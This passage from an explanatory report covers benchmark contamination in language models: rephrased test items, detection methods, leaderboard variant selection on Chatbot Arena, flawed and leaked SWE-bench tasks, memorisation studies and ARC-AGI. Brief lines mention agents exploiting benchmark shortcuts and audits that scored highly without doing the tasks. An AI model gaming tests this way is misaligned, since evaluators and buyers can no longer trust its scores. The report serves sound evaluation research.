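Later training can also hide contamination. When the team trained the models further on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for clean and lightly contaminated models but rose for models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test. These models got better at problems with changed numbers but forgot some of the memorised solutions, and in such small models the forgetting had the larger effect. A worse test result after this kind of training might therefore be a sign that the model has forgotten memorised solutions.

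### Rephrased questions

A model can also benefit from test questions that it has seen only in reworded form. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword test questions, and had it try again whenever a standard contamination check still detected the original. In one GSM8K question, for example, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" and she eats three for breakfast. In the reworded version, they "produce 16 eggs each day" and she eats three for her "morning meal".

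The researchers trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two families of models from Meta, on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. These are the results for the versions with 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on the exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
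| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, and Yang and colleagues describe the small models as on par with it on all three benchmarks. A model trained on the MMLU questions and answer options translated into Chinese also scored high on the English test, at 80.9%.

All these models are long out of date, and the result seems at odds with the MATH experiment, in which rewording removed the benefit of contamination. The models' different abilities probably explain this. The 344-million-parameter models had memorised strings of text, while a 13-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining has learned enough language to recognise a reworded question. If so, rewording a benchmark will expose memorisation in a very weak model but may miss it in a good one. Changing the numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, is a stricter test.

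### How testers look for contamination

The most common check looks for overlapping text. A developer searches the training data for every run of a set number of consecutive words or characters in a test question, and flags the question if any run appears there. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and 50-character strings for GPT-4. The method is fast, but the new version of the question about Janet's ducks passes even a search for 10-word runs, and a translation shares almost no text with the original. The method also produces false positives. Yang and colleagues show two different abstract algebra questions that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

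Developers can catch more by searching for training items that are similar in meaning to a test question. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the developer flags training items whose lists are close to the test question's. It is hard to choose a cutoff, because different questions on the same period of American history can be about as close as two versions of one question. The search also misses translations unless the embedding model was trained on several languages. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to pick out the most similar training items, and then asked GPT-4 whether each was a version of the test question. They found that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with two popular collections of training data. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in a set of exercises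 generated by GPT-3.5, so machine-written text can contaminate training data even if nobody copies the benchmark.

Developers now combine these checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity in meaning. These checks require the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. They also miss adaptation that leaves no overlap between the training and test data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, lists repeated use of one held-out test as a route of leakage.

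Likelihood tests, like the one the GSM1k team ran, use the model's probabilities instead of the training data. The tester feeds a question to the model, records the probability it gives each token, and averages the negative natural logs of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Memorised text gets low values, but so do plain, formulaic questions, so the tester needs a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one solution, which is to compare the published order of the questions with random shuffles. If the order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the benchmark, the published order should get a higher probability than the shuffles only by chance. The chance of it scoring higher than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100.

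A developer who trained on a shuffled copy would pass the order test. Training on paraphrases or translations raises the probability of the original wording much less than training on the original does. Outsiders cannot run likelihood tests on a service that returns only text. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes it, but Yang and colleagues warn that this proves little. Some models complete questions they never saw, and a model trained on a paraphrase may not complete the original.

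Comparing old and new items avoids both problems. The tester splits questions by whether they were published before or after the model's training cut-off, then compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. Because this method measures the effect on the score instead of searching for text, it can also detect training on paraphrased or translated questions. Like the rebuilt tests, it needs many items, and the two groups must be equally hard. When the training data is closed, the tester has to trust the developer's stated cut-off, which may not cover material added in later rounds of training. A question published after the cut-off may also be a reworded version of an older one.

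### Practice that is not leakage

Even a perfect comparison of old and new items will find no gap if the developer has trained the model on similar questions, because this training helps with both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give examples from published model descriptions. The developers of Qwen 1.5 put questions with answers into the pretraining data, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta compared benchmark results for different mixtures of data when developing Gemma and Llama 3. None of this requires test items in the training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call it leakage, and they treat it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

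Their correction is to give every model the same practice before the test. As the first section described, this removed the lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K. They also checked the correction on an advantage they had created themselves. They trained copies of models from before November 2023 on the practice material, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When they then gave the originals and copies the same further practice, the difference disappeared.

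Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of training computation, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained few test-like questions, did no better than guessing. After the correction, none of the three families did better than its training computation would predict. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, and one moved by 21. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

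In the follow-up on rankings, Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to 24 benchmarks, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 possible pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had agreed only moderately on which models were better (a Kendall's τ of 0.55), but after equal practice τ rose to 0.84. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The researchers interpret this factor as a model's general potential and suspect that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation. As with ImageNet, however, the models differed so widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, that most pairs of models were easy to rank.

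The choice of training examples can itself distort the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its score on a 500-problem version of MATH varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. It first trains the model on that example to teach it the format. The model then answers the test questions many times without seeing the solutions, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. To check that this did not just fit the model to those questions, they trained on half of a test and scored the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

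They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter math model and to versions that other groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but the lead almost vanished once all the models had equal practice. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage. Its developers had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model, which may have taught it something that practice with the format could not.

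### Whether practice is a fault

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should let every model have practice for a benchmark, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent it. They compare such practice to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid this training, and other athletes took it up.

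The comparison works for a race, where the only question is who runs fastest in Mexico City, but people use benchmarks to predict performance elsewhere. Children also learn arithmetic by practicing word problems, and a model that has become better at them in general has learned something its users may want. Practice with four-option questions is much less useful to someone who will never ask one. When the researchers scored MMLU without showing the models the list of options, newer models had no significant lead over older ones, which suggests that they did not know more.

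Adapting a model to a benchmark seems to be a legitimate way to train it, but it becomes a problem when a company or its customers take the higher score as evidence of knowledge or reasoning. Giving every model the same practice on the benchmark makes the comparison fair for people who study training methods or will train the model further, but not for a customer who will use it as sold. It also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems.

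### Llama 4 and the best of many variants

A company can also adapt to a leaderboard by choosing which version of a model to enter. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings measure preference, not accuracy. Visitors who ask about something unfamiliar cannot easily tell which answer is right, and may well vote for the more fluent or friendly one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences.

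In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in a ranking of AI models. Users were puzzled because the model they could download seemed worse than some that ranked below it. The likely reason, reported that spring in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

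*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared later that month, examined two million votes and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4, and that the Arena let a few companies test variants privately and withdraw the scores they did not want. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

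Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes the best score, and that the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The best score is less than x standard errors above the true value with probability Φ(x)^10, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Its median is therefore 1.50 standard errors above the true value, and its mean is 1.54. On a test of 1,000 items with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.26 points, so the company can expect to publish a score about 1.9 points too high through luck alone.

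| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

The excess is smaller if the variants make similar mistakes, as the ImageNet models did. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it falls from 1.9 points to about 1.4. Independence is a more reasonable assumption on the Arena, because each variant gets different prompts and voters.

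In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators said that every provider may test several variants, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They also promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending the Arena, says that the paper's simulated gain from choosing the best of many variants depends entirely on how much random spread the researchers assumed. According to the note, a more realistic simulation with 50 identical variants gave a gain about ten times smaller.

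The note's point about luck has some merit. After 2,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points, so the best of ten identical variants would be rated about 12 points too high, well below the gain in the paper's simulation. Another 2,000 votes would halve the excess if they were combined with the old votes, and remove it if they replaced them.

But a company doesn't normally test identical variants. If one is chattier and voters like that, it will keep its advantage however many new votes are cast. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies optimise models for people's preferences. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this avoids the main criticism, because a company that can enter dozens of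 models and quietly drop all but the best has a strong incentive to tune for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. A September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available. A company can therefore no longer list one version and release another, but it can still tune the version it releases to win votes.

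## SWE-bench Verified: leaked solutions, faulty tests and code that maintainers reject

Chatbot Arena scores models by visitors' preferences, but programming allows a stricter test because a computer can run a model's code and check whether it works. SWE-bench does this with real bugs from public software projects. For about a year and a half, AI companies treated one version, SWE-bench Verified, as the standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had published that version, advised against using it for the strongest models.

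### A bug report, a patch and a set of tests

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop open-source software together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users who find a bug describe it in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a patch, by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the main version. Projects also keep tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones.

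For each task, an AI agent gets the text of an issue and the repository's code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests to check whether the patch works. As Wu, He and colleagues explain in *BenchChecker* (2026), some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Others already pass and must continue to pass, which guards against patches that break something else. The original developer's patch serves as the reference solution.

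One task comes from Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. A user noticed problems when a "blueprint", one of Flask's building blocks, had an empty name, and suggested that Flask should raise a ValueError, a standard Python error. The developer's patch added two lines that do this.

The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, some of them broken or too vague to act on. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 that people had checked by hand to weed out such tasks. The tasks come from 12 Python projects. According to the benchmark's difficulty labels, 455 take less than an hour, 42 take one to four hours and three take longer.

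Scores climbed quickly. Wu and colleagues report that the best leaderboard result up to October 2025 was 22.4% for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 47.2% for GPT-4o (May 2024), 62.8% for Claude 3.5 (June 2024) and 78.8% for Doubao-Seed (May 2025). Some of this progress came from better harnesses, the software around the model. Among the ten highest entries, those that used Claude 4 Sonnet scored from 70.4% to 76.8%, depending on the harness.

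### The audit of 138 hard tasks

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by the magazine Communications of the ACM, sorts those reasons into narrow tests, wide tests and leakage.

A narrow test requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention. Suppose an issue reports that a program crashes on empty files. The original developer fixed this with a new function called `check_empty`, and the test calls that function by name. An agent that fixes the crash without creating a function of that name fails the test. A wide test checks for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, the developer might also have reworded an error message in the same pull request, and the tests would then require the new wording.

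OpenAI looked for such flaws in 138 tasks that models had repeatedly failed. According to Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), who cite the audit in *E2E-SWE*, 59.4% of these tasks had serious problems in the tests or the task description that could cause a correct patch to fail. OpenAI gave this figure as a minimum. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because models kept failing them, and faulty tests can cause such failures. Flaws of this kind are therefore probably rarer in the other 362 tasks, for which the audit gives no rate.

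If no solution written without seeing the reference patch could pass any of those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The real limit is higher, because some correct patches will happen to satisfy a flawed test. A model that has memorised the reference patch can reproduce the name `check_empty` and pass, while a better programmer who hasn't seen the patch fails. Flawed tests therefore increase the advantage from leaked solutions, especially near the top of the leaderboard, where most of the remaining points are in tasks that are difficult for models.

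Many flaws probably survived the check by hand partly because a test looks reasonable next to the solution its author had in mind, and the problem appears only when somebody solves the task differently. Ding and colleagues, who built their own coding benchmark at Meta, therefore reviewed their tests twice. They first compared the tests with the task descriptions, then ran agents on the tasks and examined each failure to see whether the agent or the test was at fault.

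OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder points out in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better, especially those with open models. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, and other groups have since provided some.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 in SWE-bench Verified, all in Python. The tasks are also longer. But for both benchmarks, a program collected the tasks from the history of existing repositories, and the tests are ones that developers had written for their own solutions.

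OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026. Ganhotra reports that five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and that about 30% of the public tasks, roughly 220, were broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit by the DeepSWE project, which Ding and colleagues cite, examined 789 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the tests had rejected reasonable patches in 24.0% of cases.

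Solving every sound task would give the model only about 70%, so at least 10 points of its 80.3% score must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. If it solved 80% of the sound tasks, 24 points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks may have had tests that were too easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess the conventional name for a function. The model may also have reproduced the original patch from its training data.

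The companies knew of this last possibility. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-bench Pro score because laboratories had seen signs of memorisation. Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks for memorisation had flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version.

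### What the models remember

When maintainers merge a fix on GitHub, they publish the answer to a possible benchmark task, and anyone who later copies the repository for training data copies the answer too. Wu and colleagues found that The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code that ends in September 2023, contained all 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the reference patches. Most recent models have therefore probably been trained on most of the solutions.

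A model can't necessarily recall a text it was trained on. OpenAI tested for recall and found, according to The Decoder, that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce some of the developers' own fixes from memory.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, examined recall more systematically. They divided each issue into small pieces of information and arranged these from general to specific. The model first saw only the task's identifier, such as "django__django-11999", and a few of the general pieces. It had no access to the repository, the reference patch or the tests. Human experts compared its answer with the hidden solution and looked for details that the prompt had not yet given away. They then either revealed another piece, asked the model to be more concrete, or stopped. They put each result in one of four categories:

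- no useful recall;
- the names of the files or functions that needed changing;
- the logic of the repair;
- actual lines of the patch, or details of the tests.

For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed what the researchers call clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% were in the last category.

The 18% is much stronger evidence than the 65%. The identifier names the project, and a model that knows Django well could often name the right file from a brief description of a bug it had never seen, as an experienced Django developer could. Repeated prompting also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation when a model produces specific lines of a patch it was not shown. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with bugs fixed after the models were trained, which would have shown how often the experts mistook a good guess for a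 memory.

Ding and colleagues also found signs of memorization in E2E-SWE, where an agent receives a written specification and an empty folder and must build a whole program. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a real GitHub project. The researchers split the agent's code into overlapping 12-token sequences and calculated the share that also appeared in the original project. Three Claude models each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and the highest overlap on any task was above 98%. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have looked the code up. Eight of the other ten models never exceeded 50%, and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 15%.

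SWE Atlas, a Scale AI benchmark, gave a more reassuring result. It includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and 90 tasks in which it writes tests. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, compared successful answers with the reference solutions by Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines found in both patches divided by the number found in either. An exact copy would score 1. On refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the agents they checked.

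The agents' refactoring patches overlap with the reference more than Raghavendra and colleagues suggest. They take the figures to mean that a third to half of the agents' lines matched, but two patches of equal length share about two thirds of their lines at a similarity of 0.51, and about half at 0.35. This isn't strong evidence that the agents remembered the reference, because refactoring often means moving existing code, and any two programmers who move the same function will add the same lines. The low figures for test writing are more informative, though averages can hide a few near-copies. The researchers say that their check does not rule out contamination.

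### Whether memory raised the scores

Remembering a fix does not raise a model's score if the model could have worked out the fix anyway. To measure how much memory affects scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. Their software reworded the issue, replaced the project's own names for files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. In one example, Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the final tests were unchanged.

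| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score fell by 14.4 points on 300 tasks that the researchers chose because they showed the strongest signs of leakage, so the fall is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. For the other three models, changing only the names lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue had no effect on two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points, which fits the earlier finding that a capable model recognises a reworded question.

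The agents also worked much longer on the disguised code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository because it could immediately search for the terms it knew. With the names changed, it needed 217 actions to arrive at the same patch.

Disguised code might simply be harder to read, because the name `QuerySet` indicates something about what the code does and `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that date from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But this comparison is too small to be conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified the model had lost about a quarter of its successes, and the same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Better evidence is the number of actions the model took, which rose by 76%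 on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones. The disguise therefore seems to make a model work much harder in projects it knows.

Knowing a project well is different from having seen a leaked answer, however. A developer who has worked on Django for years also finds bugs faster there than in an unfamiliar codebase, and her employer pays for this knowledge. The same familiarity is useful in a model that will work on Django, but if the model will work on a company's private code, the score on the disguised repositories is probably the better guide.

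Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker, a program that removes tasks a model has probably seen. It works on commercial models because it needs only their text output and the public history of the code. It first checks whether a repository was in the training data, using snippets that recur in the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. BenchChecker gives the model the code before the word, and the model has to supply the word. If a model would normally get 8 answers in 100 right for an unfamiliar repository, its chance of getting 20 or more right is about 1 in 8,600, so 20 correct answers would be good evidence that the repository was in the training data.

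BenchChecker then checks whether the reference patch is still in the last public version of the repository before the model's training cut-off. If so, it counts the task as contaminated. On StarCoder2, an open model with known training data, the method caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the others.

The researchers then recalculated the leaderboard of October 2025 using only the tasks that BenchChecker had not flagged. These are four of the top ten entries:

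| Harness and model | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks | All 1–4 hour tasks | Unflagged 1–4 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 19 of 42 | 9 of 25 |
| EPAM, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 14 of 42 | 6 of 25 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 14 of 42 | 5 of 21 |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 14 of 42 | 6 of 25 |

Wu and colleagues report that the top ten entries lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original scores overall, and between 20.0% and 28.6% on tasks of one to four hours. They conclude that models rely more on memory as the tasks get harder.

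The sample is too small to support that conclusion well. If any of these four agents had solved two more of the unflagged long tasks, its drop would have almost disappeared. All ten entries were also tested on nearly the same few tasks, so their similar drops are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The drops also don't grow steadily with difficulty. They average about 6% on tasks under 15 minutes, 1% on those of 15 to 60 minutes and 25% on those of one to four hours.

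BenchChecker also compares different sets of tasks, which may not be equally hard. A task usually goes unflagged because developers have since removed or rewritten the relevant code, and code that needs frequent rewriting may be harder to repair. Agents would then do worse on the unflagged tasks even if they had memorised nothing. Wu and colleagues found that the drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, and read this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The same trend would appear if the unflagged tasks were simply harder, because a very good agent solves most of the hard tasks too.

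A flag also shows only that a model probably saw the solution, not that it could use it. The ten leading entries all failed on the same 30 flagged tasks. In 16 of these, the agents edited the wrong part of the code, so a remembered patch would have been of little use.

Whatever caused the drops, the top ten entries stayed in the same order after the correction, apart from a few near-ties. This supports Hardt's view that a benchmark can rank systems correctly even when its scores are too high. However, the flagged tasks were nearly the same for all ten entries, and a company that had trained much more heavily on the solutions might have gained an advantage.

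Ding and colleagues tested the link between memory and success most directly. For each of the three Claude models, they compared success rates on tasks where more than half of the code matched the original and on all other tasks. Claude Fable 5 did 0.6 points worse on the matching tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better, and Claude Opus 5 did 9.6 points better. Each model had only 24 to 30 matching tasks, so each difference has a standard error of about 10 points. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one.

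But even a large effect would have changed the overall scores by only a few points. Opus 5 had 25 matching tasks out of 186. If memory accounted for its whole 9.6-point advantage on them, memory added 1.3 points to its total score. If the advantage was about 29 points, the upper end of the margin of error, memory added 4 points. Both figures are smaller than Opus 5's 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed little overlap. This calculation assumes that the matching tasks were otherwise as hard as the rest. Comparing how models without the overlap did on those tasks would remove the need for that assumption.

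The evidence that models remember solutions is much stronger than the evidence for how many points this adds to their scores. It probably adds several points on SWE-bench Verified, since disguising the code and removing old fixes both lowered scores. But neither method separates the effect of remembered answers from that of general knowledge of a project or differences in difficulty. To do that, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability, some trained before a particular fix became public and some after.

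### What a passed test proves

Even when a task's solution hasn't leaked and its tests are fair, passing them shows only that a patch behaved correctly in the situations the tests cover. Before merging a patch, maintainers also want code that others can read, that follows the project's conventions and that won't cause problems elsewhere.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to judge such patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from AI agents. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the researchers mixed in human patches known to be good, and that the maintainers did not know which patches came from an AI.

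The human patches serve as a baseline because reviewers sometimes reject work that others have accepted. If maintainers approved 80% of the good human patches and 40% of the AI patches, for instance, the AI's adjusted approval rate would be 40/80, or 50%. Without this adjustment, rejections caused by inconsistent reviewing would count against the agents.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that, after the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the pull requests (PRs) that passed the tests. A score of 60% would then mean that roughly 30% of issues had a patch ready to merge. According to daily.dev's summary, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 points below the test score. Maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and in some cases patches that did not do what the issue asked,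 so the tests had missed some real failures as well as matters of style.

METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, whereas a human developer normally revises a pull request after review, so many of the rejected patches might have been acceptable after one round of comments. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and the four reviewers represented only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. A maintainer might have recognised a human patch from their own project, which would inflate the human baseline and make the AI patches look worse than they were.

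The results on SWE Atlas suggest that newer agents than those METR tested have the same problem. In its refactoring tasks, agents must pass the tests and meet requirements written by experienced engineers, such as removing the old copy of a function after moving it. Every model passed the tests on between 60% and 80% of the tasks. Pass rates for the engineers' requirements were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best combined result, meeting both conditions on 48.6% of the tasks. Another language model judged whether the patches met the requirements, but it agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 200 judgements.

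Narrow and wide tests lower a coding score by failing patches that a maintainer might have accepted, while ordinary tests raise it by passing patches that a maintainer would reject. These errors may partly cancel out in the total score, but a buyer cannot assume that they do, and the result for any single task can still be wrong.

Audits such as BenchJack (May 2026) have obtained high scores on agent benchmarks without doing the tasks, so a score also depends on how evaluators detect and count runs that skip the tasks.

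### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes a publishing rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to disclose how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions they took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

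OpenAI's two audits fell short of this because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdicts on individual tasks. If it had listed the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, anyone could have removed them, recalculated every score on the leaderboard, and checked whether the engineers' judgements were reasonable.

Ding and colleagues used another model to examine the failures in 744 attempts at tasks from E2E-SWE, a newer benchmark. The model attributed at least one failure to a flawed task in 3.9% of the attempts, and correcting these failures would have changed the result in 2.2% of the attempts. The researchers published these figures with their overlap measurements and warn that the judging model may have mistaken some real errors for flawed tasks.

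Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Private tasks are less likely to leak, and publishing them would remove that advantage. To keep the tasks private, a company could let an outside auditor inspect them and publish the error rate, so that buyers would know how far to trust the score.

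## ARC-AGI: hidden, unfamiliar tasks and the software around the model

Keeping test items private stops a model from recalling their answers, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar items. The designers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, try to make such practice less useful by giving every puzzle a rule of its own. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. (ARC-AGI has no connection with the multiple-choice question set called ARC.)

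### A new rule in every puzzle

*System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) describes an ARC-AGI puzzle as three to five pairs of coloured grids and one new grid. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to the new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the second contains only the largest, repainted in the colour of the smallest. The new grid might have more shapes than any of the examples. There are no answer options, so the solver must give the colour of every cell in the output grid.

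Three to five examples are too few for a system to learn the rule statistically. Knowing a lot of facts doesn't help either, because the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version of the benchmark, people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1.

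The winner of a 2020 competition still solved about 20% of these puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) therefore introduced puzzles in the same format that are harder to solve this way. They take people about five minutes each.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

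One environment, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out how to move, what happens on meeting a guard and how the patrols behave, and then plan a route. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, did this when given programming tools. Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, added others for combat and the patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw.

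The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. With five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that completes the first four at human efficiency and fails the last gets 10/15, or about 67%.

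A model that scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have solved a different percentage of the tasks. It could have completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or played as efficiently as people but missed many of the later levels. Missed levels are the more likely explanation, because ARC Prize has observed that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

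Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them finished. Humans can therefore solve 100% of the environments as a group, but one person would not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Three sets of games

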